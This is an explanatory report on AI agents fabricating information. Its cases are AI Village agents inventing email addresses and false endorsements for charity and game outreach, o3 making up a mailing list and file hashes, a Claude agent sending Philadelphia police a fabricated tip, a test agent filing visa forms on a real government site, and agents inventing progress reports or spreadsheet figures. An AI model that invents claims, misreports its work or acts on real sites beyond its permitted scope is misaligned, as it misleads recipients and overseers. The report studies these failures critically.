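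The nonprofit Sage runs the Village and publishes its findings as AI Digest. Each agent has a Google Workspace account with a Gmail mailbox, and all the agents share a group chat. Staff post a goal and then mostly leave the agents alone. By late October 2025, the agents were running for four hours a day, according to AI Digest's timeline.

According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent decides what to add to its memory file after 40 actions, such as clicks or chat messages, and summarises the file when it grows too long. An address marked as a guess can lose that label in the process, as o3's placeholders did.

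### How many emails reached anyone?

On 20 October, Sage's Adam Binksmith told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a household may qualify for. The agents meant to promote the tool on Reddit, but the site blocked them. On 28 October, three days before the goal ended, Gemini 2.5 Pro said the agents should immediately switch to emailing charities. By the end of that day they had contacted more than 50 organisations, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

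On 3 November, the agents started on their next goal, which was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built one and, from 10 to 14 November, promoted it by email to game journalists, schools and the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations.

According to Tekofsky, the four senders were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5. They invented most of the addresses, and only "a few dozen" of the roughly 300 emails reached a person. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60, that is 8% to 20% of the emails.

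Sage appears to have added the delivery figure of "a few dozen" later. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quoted the passage as it stood on 26 December, without any delivery figure. In that version, the agents "sent about 300 emails" and "luckily" their fanciful nature "protects us as well", since they had invented most of the addresses. The current version has "attempted to send" instead, drops "luckily", and adds that Sage has since told the agents to send no unsolicited email. Tekofsky does not explain how anyone arrived at "a few dozen", and the number makes the campaign look less intrusive at a time when Sage was being criticised for intruding.

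The project's own recaps give different numbers, including some for the puzzle game in AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*:

| Emails counted | Number | Reported outcome | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both campaigns | About 300 attempted | A few dozen reached a person | Tekofsky |
| Charities, by 30 October | 60–70 or more | Three bounces on the first day, "several more" on the second | AI Digest |
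| Puzzle game, all recipients | 120–150 | No overall figure | AI Digest |
| Puzzle game, healthcare (Haiku 4.5) | 60 | No bounces | AI Digest |
| Puzzle game, technology and gaming (Opus 4.1) | 29 | Six bounces | AI Digest |

In the recaps, the two campaigns total 180 to 220 emails, well short of 300. Follow-up messages to the same organisations may explain some of the difference.

The two accounts differ more on how many emails were delivered. In the last two rows, 83 of 89 emails did not bounce, and the agents counted all 83 as delivered. That is more than a few dozen from only part of one campaign. But an email can fail to reach anyone without bouncing. Some mail servers accept messages for any name at their domain and discard them later, spam filters can remove mail silently, and a mailbox may go unread. Both accounts could therefore be roughly right if the agents counted accepted messages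 and Tekofsky counted people reached.

Visits to the game's website suggest that somebody opened a few of the emails. The agents attributed 45% to 57% of about 25 visitors to email, or 11 to 14 people, though security software that checks links can also register as a visitor. They also claimed that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click, which would be about 17 of 60, more than all the visitors they had attributed to email.

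The recaps should be treated with caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the senders, wrote them, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. A better count is possible because the Village publishes its transcripts. Willison downloaded one day's records from its replay page and used them to reconstruct the history of a single email almost minute by minute. Someone could do the same for all 300 emails, noting which addresses the agents had read on a web page and which ones bounced.

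### Guessing an address and testing it

Salespeople guess email addresses too. Suppose a salesperson wants to reach Maria Lopez, the charity director from the earlier example, and finds a colleague's address, john.smith@example.org, in a press release. The organisation probably uses the same format for her address, so maria.lopez@example.org is a reasonable guess. Without the colleague's address, mlopez@ and maria@ would be about as likely.

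The salesperson can then test the guess before writing to anyone. A checking program connects to the mail server for example.org, gives maria.lopez as the recipient, and waits for the server to accept or refuse the address. It disconnects before sending any message text. A refusal usually rules the address out, but an acceptance is weaker evidence because some servers accept every name.

An agent may invent the same address that a salesperson would guess and test, but it does so without the salesperson's two pieces of evidence, the colleague's address and the server's response. The salesperson also knows that the address is still a guess.

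AI Digest reports that the agents sending the healthcare emails found that an address made of the word "wellness" and an organisation's domain rarely bounced at regional healthcare systems. An agent can write such an address without knowing a staff member's name, and many organisations do have mailboxes named after a department. By the sixtieth email the agents had some evidence for the pattern, but they had gathered it by sending promotional mail to the organisations. The first wellness@ address was invented unless an agent had seen one published somewhere, which AI Digest does not mention.

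### What the agents did after a bounce

Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the four senders, had made this mistake before. During the Village's first fundraiser, in spring 2025, it wrote a thank-you email to donors in Gmail and then made up an address. According to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, a human had to point out that the address was not real and that debugging would not help.

In the charity campaign, the first three bounces arrived on the day the emails went out. The next morning the agents found more, along with some automatic replies and a polite refusal from the aid organisation Heifer International. They responded by writing urgent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, contacting about 20 more organisations, and drafting templates for another round of follow-ups. By 30 October they had still received no substantive reply, and they continued until they had written to every organisation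 on their tracking sheet. AI Digest's recap does not describe any agent going back to a charity's website to find the right address.

The recap suggests that nobody answered because charities take days or weeks to reply. That may be true of the emails that arrived, but waiting longer would not have brought replies from invented addresses.

The agents reacted more sensibly in the puzzle-game campaign. On 12 November they noticed that about 21% of the technology and gaming emails had bounced, while none of the healthcare emails had. They paused to check their contacts, then made an "Email Reliability Matrix", which rated addresses such as wellness@, tips@ and partnerships@ above general ones such as contact@ and hello@.

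The difference in bounces is probably real. If bounces occurred at random, all six would be among Opus's 29 emails less than once in a thousand times. But the two groups of emails also differed in sender and sector, so the style of address may not be the cause. A worse flaw in the matrix is that choosing addresses because they do not bounce favours domains whose servers accept all mail, where invented addresses go undetected. Fewer bounces therefore did not mean that the agents knew whom they were writing to.

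### Partners and players who did not exist

Many of the emails that did arrive contained invented claims. The best documented of these was based on Heifer's refusal. Tekofsky reports that two Heifer representatives turned down the benefits tool in separate replies, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich describes a single reply and thinks it was probably automated. In neither account did Heifer praise the tool.

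Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that they could cite this as social proof. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received. It recorded both the refusal and Sonnet's claim in its memory file, which was included in every later prompt, and then wrote emails that relied on the claim.

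The agents added to the claim as they repeated it. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two other charities that were supposedly about to start using it. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer saw potential in it for addiction recovery programmes. According to an email Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, "cutting manual screening time by 90%".

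Sonnet 4.5's first inference is still in the project's published history. In the recap, the same model wrote that Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener".

The agents could have corrected the Heifer claim by checking their own inboxes, but they had no original source to check for their claims about the puzzle game. Sonnet 4.5 made a false claim from the start, telling the games YouTuber Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years". The others started out accurately and began to add false claims after about five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, Opus wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Promotional emails normally mention satisfied users, but the game had launched that month and had hardly any.

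Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote seven emails each. GPT-5's showed the same pattern of false endorsements, while Gemini's were truthful. Tekofsky is inclined to call Gemini the most honest agent in the Village, but seven emails is weak evidence, since the Claude models could take up to ten to make a false claim. Gemini had also lost access to its mailbox for much of the charity campaign, when the Heifer claim was spreading.

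### The list of 93 people

Several months earlier, the Village's agents had spent days looking for a contact list that never existed. Their goal in May and June 2025 was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, as well as a budget and a phone, and told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", named after the story.

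All four agents searched for the contents for four days, although several humans told them there were none. At one point o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and people use it to confirm that two copies match. Nobody can calculate one for a file that doesn't exist, so o3 was supporting an earlier invention with made-up hashes that looked like a technical check.

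Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Its list contained the addresses of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's list also had the contact addresses of three venues.

On 13 June, Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that no responses to their sign-up form had been lost. One of them had probably hallucinated the lost responses, he wrote, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The two recaps disagree about when the search took place, but Binksmith's explanation fits both. Each agent could find the list in its own notes and in the other agents' notes, but all of these entries came from one message by o3.

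Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode or a similar one, in which agents treated a human's correction about a nonexistent document as gaslighting. The agents pointed to their search logs, which showed that they had searched but not whether the document existed.

Meanwhile, real people had begun to sign up. Two days before the event, Opus 4 opened the actual form and found eight names.

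### When an agent found a real address

The Village's most notorious email went to a correct address. On 22 December 2025, Binksmith asked the agents to carry out random acts of kindness, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents sent thank-you notes and counted those instead of confirmations. By Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts, while AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

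That day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Programmers store their changes to Go on the website GitHub as commits, and adding ".patch" to a commit's web address reveals its author's email address, even when the author's profile hides it. Opus found Pike's address this way and noted its source. It sent the email about six minutes after reporting that it had found the address.

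It then ran a check that the agents called Law M. It confirmed that it had clicked Send, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. All three would have looked the same with an invented address, at least until a bounce message arrived.

Pike posted furiously about it on the social network Bluesky. Two other programmers complained directly to the Village. Dan Abramov asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed why spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, answered "Stop." AI Digest's recap dates both complaints to 18:10 UTC on 25 December. According to its log, Opus wrote to van Rossum 18 minutes later, so either the recap's time is wrong or another agent had written to him earlier.

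Opus 4.5 was a newer model than the four that had emailed the charities, which might explain why it looked for a real address. The choice of recipients probably mattered at least as much, because programmers, unlike most charity directors, leave their addresses in commits. Haiku 4.5 took part in both campaigns, so comparing the addresses it used in November and December would help to separate the two explanations, but AI Digest has not published such a comparison.

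### Is the invented address the real problem?

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought that the Village's article on the autumn emails "completely misses the point". He took it for granted that agents make mistakes, and thought it was wrong to let them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

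Binksmith replied that Sage gives the agents email accounts to see how well they handle real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He said the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and the time they had wasted was probably minimal. But he conceded that Sage should probably have acted during the poverty goal, when the agents first wrote to organisations. He said Sage now tells them, in their prompts and by message, not to send unsolicited email. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* as adding that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

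Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy because Sage could disable the accounts instead. He changed his mind because an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere.

Willison has the stronger argument about the addresses. The invented addresses, which the original article treated as a lucky safeguard, worked as one only while the agents were bad at finding people, and by December one agent had become good at it. Even before then the protection was incomplete, because an invented address can belong to someone.

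But his objection covers only part of what was wrong with the autumn emails. Pike received accurate praste with a notice that it came from an AI system, whereas the charities received false statements about a named organisation's use of a tool meant for people in poverty. Those false statements were the worse fault, and a human reviewer who approved writing to the charities without checking the Heifer claim would have let them through.

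### Do commercial sales agents do the same?

Companies also sell agents that find and contact potential customers, but there is much less public evidence about what those agents invent. The best documented case concerns 11x, a startup whose product, according to Futurism, makes phone calls, collects data and schedules meetings. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that 11x's phone agent was naming the data company ZoomInfo as a customer. ZoomInfo said it had only run a one-month trial, in which the product did "significantly worse" than ZoomInfo's sales staff.

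The phone agent probably did not invent this customer. ZoomInfo complained that 11x itself had been making the claim on its website and in sales calls since November, so the agent may have been repeating what the company told it. ZoomInfo also sells sales automation, so it is not a neutral judge of a rival product, but the case is still a good reason to discount what vendors publish about their own results.

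Recipients have also documented AI-written outreach. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in personalised promotional emails that read as though someone had told an AI to find 500 people and write to each of them. Sloan considers these emails worse than ordinary mass mailings because they are "fundamentally dishonest". Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10.

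The reported emails all reached the people who wrote about them, so the senders had working addresses. When an agent gets an address wrong, the intended recipient never sees the email and can't report it. Invented addresses would show up mainly in the bounce records of companies that run sales agents, and those companies have little reason to publish these records.

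## How did an agent filling in web forms invent a murder witness?

On the night of 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near a street named on the case's web page. Anthropic had told the agent to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. This page had a tip form, and the agent filled it in with a made-up sighting.

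Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October without naming the police department. The department identified itself and the website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, before Anthropic published its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) took the company's account of the test from the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length, including the agent's instructions and the text of the tip.

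### What Anthropic forbade and what it left open

The agent's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so on each page it had to decide what a visitor might want to do and then do it. On a bakery's website with an enquiry form, for example, it might decide to order a birthday cake. It would then need a date, a flavour and a number of guests, but there would be no customer to supply them. It could make them up or choose a task that needs no such details, such as finding the opening hours.

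On the police page, the agent chose to submit a tip. People who submit tips have usually seen or heard something, but the agent had no such knowledge of the killing, and neither Anthropic nor the website could have supplied it. The office shop's agent could have asked somebody for the real Venmo account, but here there was no correct value to ask for. The agent could still have done something else on the page or reported that it had found no suitable task.

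According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had instructed the agent never to do any of the following:

- log in
- create an account
- enter personal data
- make a purchase
- submit anything destructive

Anthropic added that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

An agent can usually recognise a login box or a checkout from the page, but it has to judge for itself what counts as destructive. Programmers normally use the word for actions that delete or overwrite something, as Replit's agent did to Lemkin's database. A tip only adds a record, so in this sense the agent followed the rule. In ordinary English, though, a false statement to homicide detectives could well be destructive, and Novaknown's headline implies this by putting the instruction next to the tip.

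Anthropic's instructions had a gap, but it still listed the behaviour as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". That seems right, because a person with the same loose instructions would have known not to send the police a made-up sighting.

A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip. It would also have blocked much of what people do on websites, since even a search box is usually a form. Anthropic could instead have allowed searches and banned messages to other people, but the agent would still have had to tell the two apart.

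### What the tip contained

The tip was three sentences long. It began "I may have information regarding this case" (also quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The agent then claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" around the street during "that time period". It ended the tip with "Please contact me if this information is relevant" but left the name and contact fields empty.

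| Part of the tip | What the agent had to base it on |
|---|---|
| The case | The web page, which concerned a real unsolved homicide |
| The street | The web page, which named it |
| "That time period" | Probably a date on the web page |
| "The description" | Nothing, because the page did not describe the perpetrator |
| The sighting | Nothing |
| "Contact me" | Nothing, because there was no witness to contact |

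The tip's reference to a description is the clearest sign of how the agent wrote it. Police appeals often describe a suspect, and people who respond often say they saw someone who fits the description. The agent probably completed this pattern, as the AI Village's agents did with email addresses.

The agent invented less than some of the coverage suggests. It did not claim to have seen the killing, though both Novaknown and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, call the tip an eyewitness account. The agent did not describe a face, clothing or a car, or give a time of day. The only specific detail in the tip, the street, was accurate.

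This vagueness would have made the tip hard to disprove. If a witness reports a man in a red jacket running down the street at 9:15, detectives can look for him on camera footage. They can do little with "someone matching the description" except ask the witness what that means, and this witness had left no name or number.

The agent may have left the fields empty because it was told not to enter personal data. If so, following that instruction made the invention harder to expose, since a detective who tried to reach the witness would soon have become suspicious. The police would not have found the blank fields odd, because people with information about a killing often want to stay anonymous.

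They also show that the agent did not have to invent an identity, because the form accepted a tip with no name, whereas an email tool rejects a message with no recipient. The pressure to invent came from the task the agent had chosen, because a tip has to contain some information about the case.

### How the police learned of it

The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) it went no further. Novaknown reports instead that the email notifying the police of the tip went to spam. Neither outlet explains what triggered the filter, but it may have been the empty fields or some sign of automated browsing. A spam filter cannot check whether a sighting took place, so it might have treated a real witness's tip the same way.

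The tip came to light in this order:

1. **18 July, 11:27 p.m.** The agent submits the tip. The time comes from the police.
2. **28 September.** Anthropic finds the tip in its own test logs.
3. **7 October.** Anthropic notifies the police, according to the department. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) cites Sergeant Eric Gripp for this date.
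4. **8 October.** Anthropic shares its finding with the police, according to a note at the end of its report.
5. **After the notice.** The police search the website's records and find the tip.
6. **9 October.** The case becomes public.

Both dates for the notice are probably right. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October and met with it the next day, so the company may have dated the notice from the meeting, where it could present the details.

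It is harder to justify why Anthropic first contacted the police nine days after its discovery. Anthropic said it shared the finding "as soon as our technical review was complete". The review took time because the company had to establish which test had sent the tip and whether there were others. But on the first day it could have asked the police to disregard the tip, and sent the explanation later.

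The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By their own dates, the delay was 81 days, closer to three months. They had little chance of finding the tip themselves. It was in spam, and even an officer who read it would have seen what looked like an ordinary, rather vague anonymous tip. Only Anthropic's logs showed that an AI agent had written it.

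The police records show when the tip arrived, but not what instructions the agent had or why it wrote what it did, so they confirm only part of Anthropic's account. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, called Anthropic's voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

### Was it only example content?

Anthropic concluded that the agent was probably producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", but said its view of these cases "may change with further analysis".

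The tip itself mostly supports this reading. It accused nobody and gave detectives no lead to follow, whereas people who lie to the police about a killing usually want them to believe something in particular, often to protect a friend or get an enemy arrested. The false tip served no purpose for the agent beyond completing a task it had chosen itself, and its instructions included the word "example".

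Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation does not fit the tip well, because nothing had blocked the agent and it had many other tasks to choose from.

Bot Mutiny does not quote the agent's reasoning just before it submitted the form, which would be the best evidence. If the agent had written that it needed sample text for the message box, Anthropic's reading would be much stronger. But if it had considered that detectives might act on the tip and sent it anyway, "example content" would be a poor description. Anthropic has the transcript but says only that Claude "appears" to have been producing examples, which suggests that the transcript did not settle the question.

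The police department's objection does not depend on what the agent intended. According to the BBC, the department saw no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide. In the statement that Fortune quotes, it also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

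Anthropic and the police can both be right, since the company was explaining why the agent wrote the tip and the department was describing what it received. But "example content" is a weak defence, because the word "example" appeared only in Anthropic's instructions, which the police could not see. Programmers testing a live form often type something like "TEST, PLEASE IGNORE". If the agent had done the same, anyone who opened the tip would have known it was a test.

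The tip did little harm, partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, and the department's own account supports this. Without the filter, a detective might have spent an hour on the tip before giving up, or told the victim's family that a witness had come forward.

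It would be more worrying if the agent had sent many such messages, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune reports how many pages it visited or how many other forms it submitted. Anthropic's category covers sensitive forms, which would probably not include an enquiry about a birthday cake. A baker who replied to such an enquiry and heard nothing back would assume the customer had changed their mind. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checks its monitoring.

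### Did an agent also invent visa applicants?

Another Anthropic test sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. A department official said that a model under test had submitted one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). All were for non-immigrant visas, which cover temporary stays such as holidays and study, and went through the public form on the department's website. The official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October.

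*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) gives the fullest explanation, but it is a weaker source and cites nothing to support this account. It reports that Anthropic had asked the model to complete a practice version of a government form, and that when the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the real website and submitted incomplete applications there.

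Fortune describes what is probably the same incident, although it does not name the State Department. It says a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This could mean that the agent was supposed to fill in forms on the real website without submitting them, whereas Cross says it was on the wrong website. Both accounts could be correct if Anthropic had told the agent to fill in the practice form and stop before submitting it.

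If Cross is right, the visa applications fit Anthropic's idea of persistence much better than the police tip does. The agent lacked a working practice page, and the replacement it found was the State Department's real form. Any invention would have been in what it typed into that form.

No public account establishes what that was. A visa application needs a name, a date of birth, a passport number and some travel plans, and these could have come from several places:

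- **Anthropic's testers supplied them.** A test of form-filling often comes with a fictional applicant whose details the agent has to enter correctly. These would be synthetic data, which the agent copied faithfully into the wrong website.
- **The agent made them up.** The testers may have asked for a completed form without saying who the applicant was. The agent would then have invented 20 applicants, or the same one 20 times.
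- **The agent had some of the details and invented the rest.** This could happen if the real form had fields that the practice version lacked.

The first explanation is somewhat more likely. Anthropic had reportedly built a practice page for this form, and testers who build one usually prepare an applicant as well. If the applications were incomplete, that is also slight evidence that the agent didn't invent everything, because an agent willing to make up a passport number could have made up the rest. But only Cross calls them incomplete, and the word might refer to a missing photograph or signature.

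The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had created days earlier, used stronger language, referring to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It was describing all of Anthropic's incidents together and did not mention what anyone had entered on a visa form, so "fraudulent" does not necessarily mean that there were false applicants. The task force also told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", without identifying any.

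The model's identity is uncertain too. Cross says only that it was not a frontier model, which could describe Haiku 4.5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a different model filed the police tip, but cites no source for this.

The 19 applications in August may all come from a single faulty test, since evaluators often run the same task many times. Cross also reports that in July Anthropic began the internal audit that uncovered the incidents. If so, the audit was already under way when the agent submitted most of the applications.

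The State Department could check whether all 19 applications have the same passport number, which would suggest that the testers had supplied an applicant. A different number on each would suggest that the agent invented them, though the testers could also have prepared several applicants. Anthropic's transcripts would be stronger evidence, because any details the testers supplied should appear there before the agent typed them into the form.

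## Why do agents report figures and progress that nobody measured?

Agents have invented figures when asked about work nobody had done and when they could not read the document containing the real numbers. In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff recorded examples of invented progress at a start-up he had staffed with agents. The same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford watched an agent fill a spreadsheet with made-up expenses after it failed to read the bills. The agents did not send these inventions to a charity or the police, so only the people who had asked for the figures were likely to notice.

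### A progress report on an app that did not exist

Ratliff founded HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 to test the claim that agents could replace employees, and told its story in the second season of his podcast, Shell Game. Among its agents, Kyle was chief executive, Megan ran marketing and sales, Ash was chief technology officer, Jennifer was head of HR and Tyler was a junior sales associate. They could use email, Slack and the phone. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student, helped Ratliff build the system behind them. The company planned to make Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people who are tempted to procrastinate and sends them a summary.

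The agents did nothing until an email, message or call prompted them. Ratliff grew tired of this and set up calendar invitations that triggered them to act and check in with each other. Soon they were phoning him out of the blue. In Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), he plays a call in which Ash gave him an update on Sloth Surf:

- User testing had finished the previous Friday, and people loved the app's recommendations.
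- Someone called Alex had improved mobile performance by about 40% in one day.
- The back end (the part of an app that runs on a server) was solid after some repairs.
- Someone called Sarah had produced marketing materials that needed review by Thursday.

Nobody had tested the app, and it had no back end. Alex and Sarah did not exist. The office shop's agent had also invented a colleague named Sarah.

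A 40% improvement requires two measurements, such as page load times of five seconds before a change and three seconds after, but Ash had no measurements. Ratliff noticed immediately because he was the company's only human founder and would have known about any user tests. An executive with a hundred employees might well have believed the same report, which included a problem, the person who fixed it and a deadline.

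When Ratliff objected, Ash said it had no current information on the app's status, which it should have said at first. Ratliff says the facts were in Ash's stored memory, but the agents could not always find what they needed there. His calendar invitations may have made this worse by prompting the agents to check in even when nothing had happened. Bohacek also blamed training models on human ratings, which he said favour answers that sound helpful over factual ones.

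Ash's call was one of many. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalled agents phoning with made-up claims that they had done user testing and had 200 users. Kyle told the others on Slack that Sloth Surf had been "testing really well in our internal discussions", although discussing an app does not test it. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that Kyle also claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff told Scientific American, in *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, that it had raised nothing.

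In the same interview, he said about 10% of what the agents told him was completely made up. This seems to be an impression, since he does not describe keeping a tally.

The recordings are good evidence of what these agents said, but not of how often agents in general say such things. Ratliff was making an entertaining show. When Bohacek talked about stopping the agents if anything went wrong, Ratliff replied that he wanted things to go "absolutely insane". He also turned up the agents' temperature setting, which makes a model's output less predictable, to get livelier ideas out of their meetings. He knew this made the agents more likely to make things up. He does not say what the setting was when Ash called.

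### How an invention entered an agent's memory

In Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), the agents at first forgot every phone call as soon as it ended. When Ratliff asked Megan, one of the agents, whether it was still happy with the company's name, Megan replied that it had been having doubts about "Data Sync", which was not the name they had agreed on. Megan had no record of the earlier conversation, so Ratliff gave each agent a document for keeping a record of its past.

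Bohacek then helped to automate this. According to Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), when an email or Slack message arrived, the agent worked out what the sender wanted, checked its memory document, did the work and replied. The system then added a summary of the exchange to the document.

This helped Megan to remember the company's name, but it also preserved inventions. The best example is Kyle's career. Ratliff's original prompt said little more than that Kyle was a serial entrepreneur who loved to "rise and grind". The rest came about as follows:

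1. Ratliff phoned Kyle and asked about its background.
2. Kyle had no information about this, so it said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups, one of them in financial technology.
3. The claim went into Kyle's memory document.
4. When someone asked again, Kyle found the claim in the document and repeated it, which reinforced it.

By February 2026, Ratliff thought the document was about 300 pages long.

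Kyle invented its degree once, during a phone call, and then copied it from its own notes. Anyone who searched those notes for evidence of the degree would have found it, perhaps several times, but every entry came from that one call. Similarly, the AI Village's many notes about a list of 93 people came from one message from o3. Ratliff does not mention any label in the document separating what he had told Kyle from what Kyle had made up.

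Ratliff says that even if he told the agents to state only facts that existed in their memory, they would still make things up. Such a rule failed with Ash because the agent did not find the true information. The missing labels meant that it would have failed with Kyle even if the agent had followed it perfectly, because the Stanford degree was in its memory.

Rock-Torcivia writes that an agent's invention became a permanent fact in its memory, which it would then recall as true. But agents recalled their memories inconsistently. Kyle, for example, occasionally denied being an AI, although its document recorded that it was one. An agent could therefore repeat an invention for weeks and then fail to mention it, or contradict it with a new one.

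Ash's 40% figure may also have originated before the phone call. Ash said it had recently spoken with Megan about the app, and by then the agents were calling each other without Ratliff's knowledge. If Megan made up the user tests in one of those calls, Ash was repeating what Megan had told it. Ash's memory document could show whether this happened, but Ratliff does not say he checked it.

It is also unclear what the document recorded about the call itself. A note that Ratliff had rejected the update would have been useful, but if the summary said only that Ash had briefed him on user testing, the document would have recorded the false claim a second time.

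Even an accurate record of the correction might not have changed Ash's later behavior much. In *Launch*, a later episode of Shell Game, Ratliff says the agents were not learning from the experiences in their documents, because the underlying model stayed the same. Ash promised to share only real facts from then on, but the promise could affect a later call only if Ash found it in its notes.

Outsiders could add false memories too. Ratliff found that if a stranger wrote to Kyle about an invented trip together, Kyle would say it remembered the trip and describe where they had eaten. The exchange then went into Kyle's memory, so Kyle would later treat the stranger as an old friend.

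The agents were more reliable when Ratliff could try out their work. Ash later wrote code for Sloth Surf, which Ratliff tested and improved with another coding tool, and by February 2026 he said thousands of people were using the app. If a button does not work, anyone who clicks on it will find out. Lemkin caught Replit's false report of a passed test in a similar way, when part of his app failed. Ratliff could not check a claim about last week's user testing by trying out the app.

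### The bills an agent could not read

Ratliff's agents had no results to report, but an agent may also invent figures when it has a file containing the real ones. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same 16 office tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, mouse clicks and typing. They also ran four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and an open-source agent called OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

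One agent had to copy data from scanned bills into an Excel file, a task people found trivial. It struggled to read the images, made up plausible numbers and handed them over in a spreadsheet. It did not mention the problem, even in the reasoning it wrote along the way.

The researchers had a separate language model label each stage of the work, but the labels didn't help either. In what appears to be the same task, the model labelled the agent as creating a program "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", so a supervisor who read only the labels would have thought it was following instructions. The agent was actually making up five entries and exporting them to Excel.

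The agent's visual perception was only part of the problem, because it already had access to the missing data. When Wang and colleagues showed it a description of how a person had done the task, it opened the bills one at a time, extracted the data and completed the task correctly.

Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports that a user had supplied as PDFs, so it searched the web for the companies' reports and used those instead. Those figures at least had a source, although not the one the user had chosen. This worked only because the reports were public, and it would not work for a company's private accounts.

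Wang and colleagues call fabrication common, but their main text gives no rate. They suggest that training may encourage it by rewarding a model for its output without checking how the model produced it. An agent trained this way could get the same reward for filling a spreadsheet with invented expenses as for filling it with real ones.

The researchers measured quality with programs that checked each task at several stages. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. Where the paper's introduction calls agents up to 96.6% faster, the figure is a reduction in the number of actions, not in time.

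The agents were fast even when they did the work properly. The time saved was 88.6% across all tasks and almost the same on those completed successfully. Invention alone therefore doesn't explain their speed, although making up five expenses is quicker than reading five bills.

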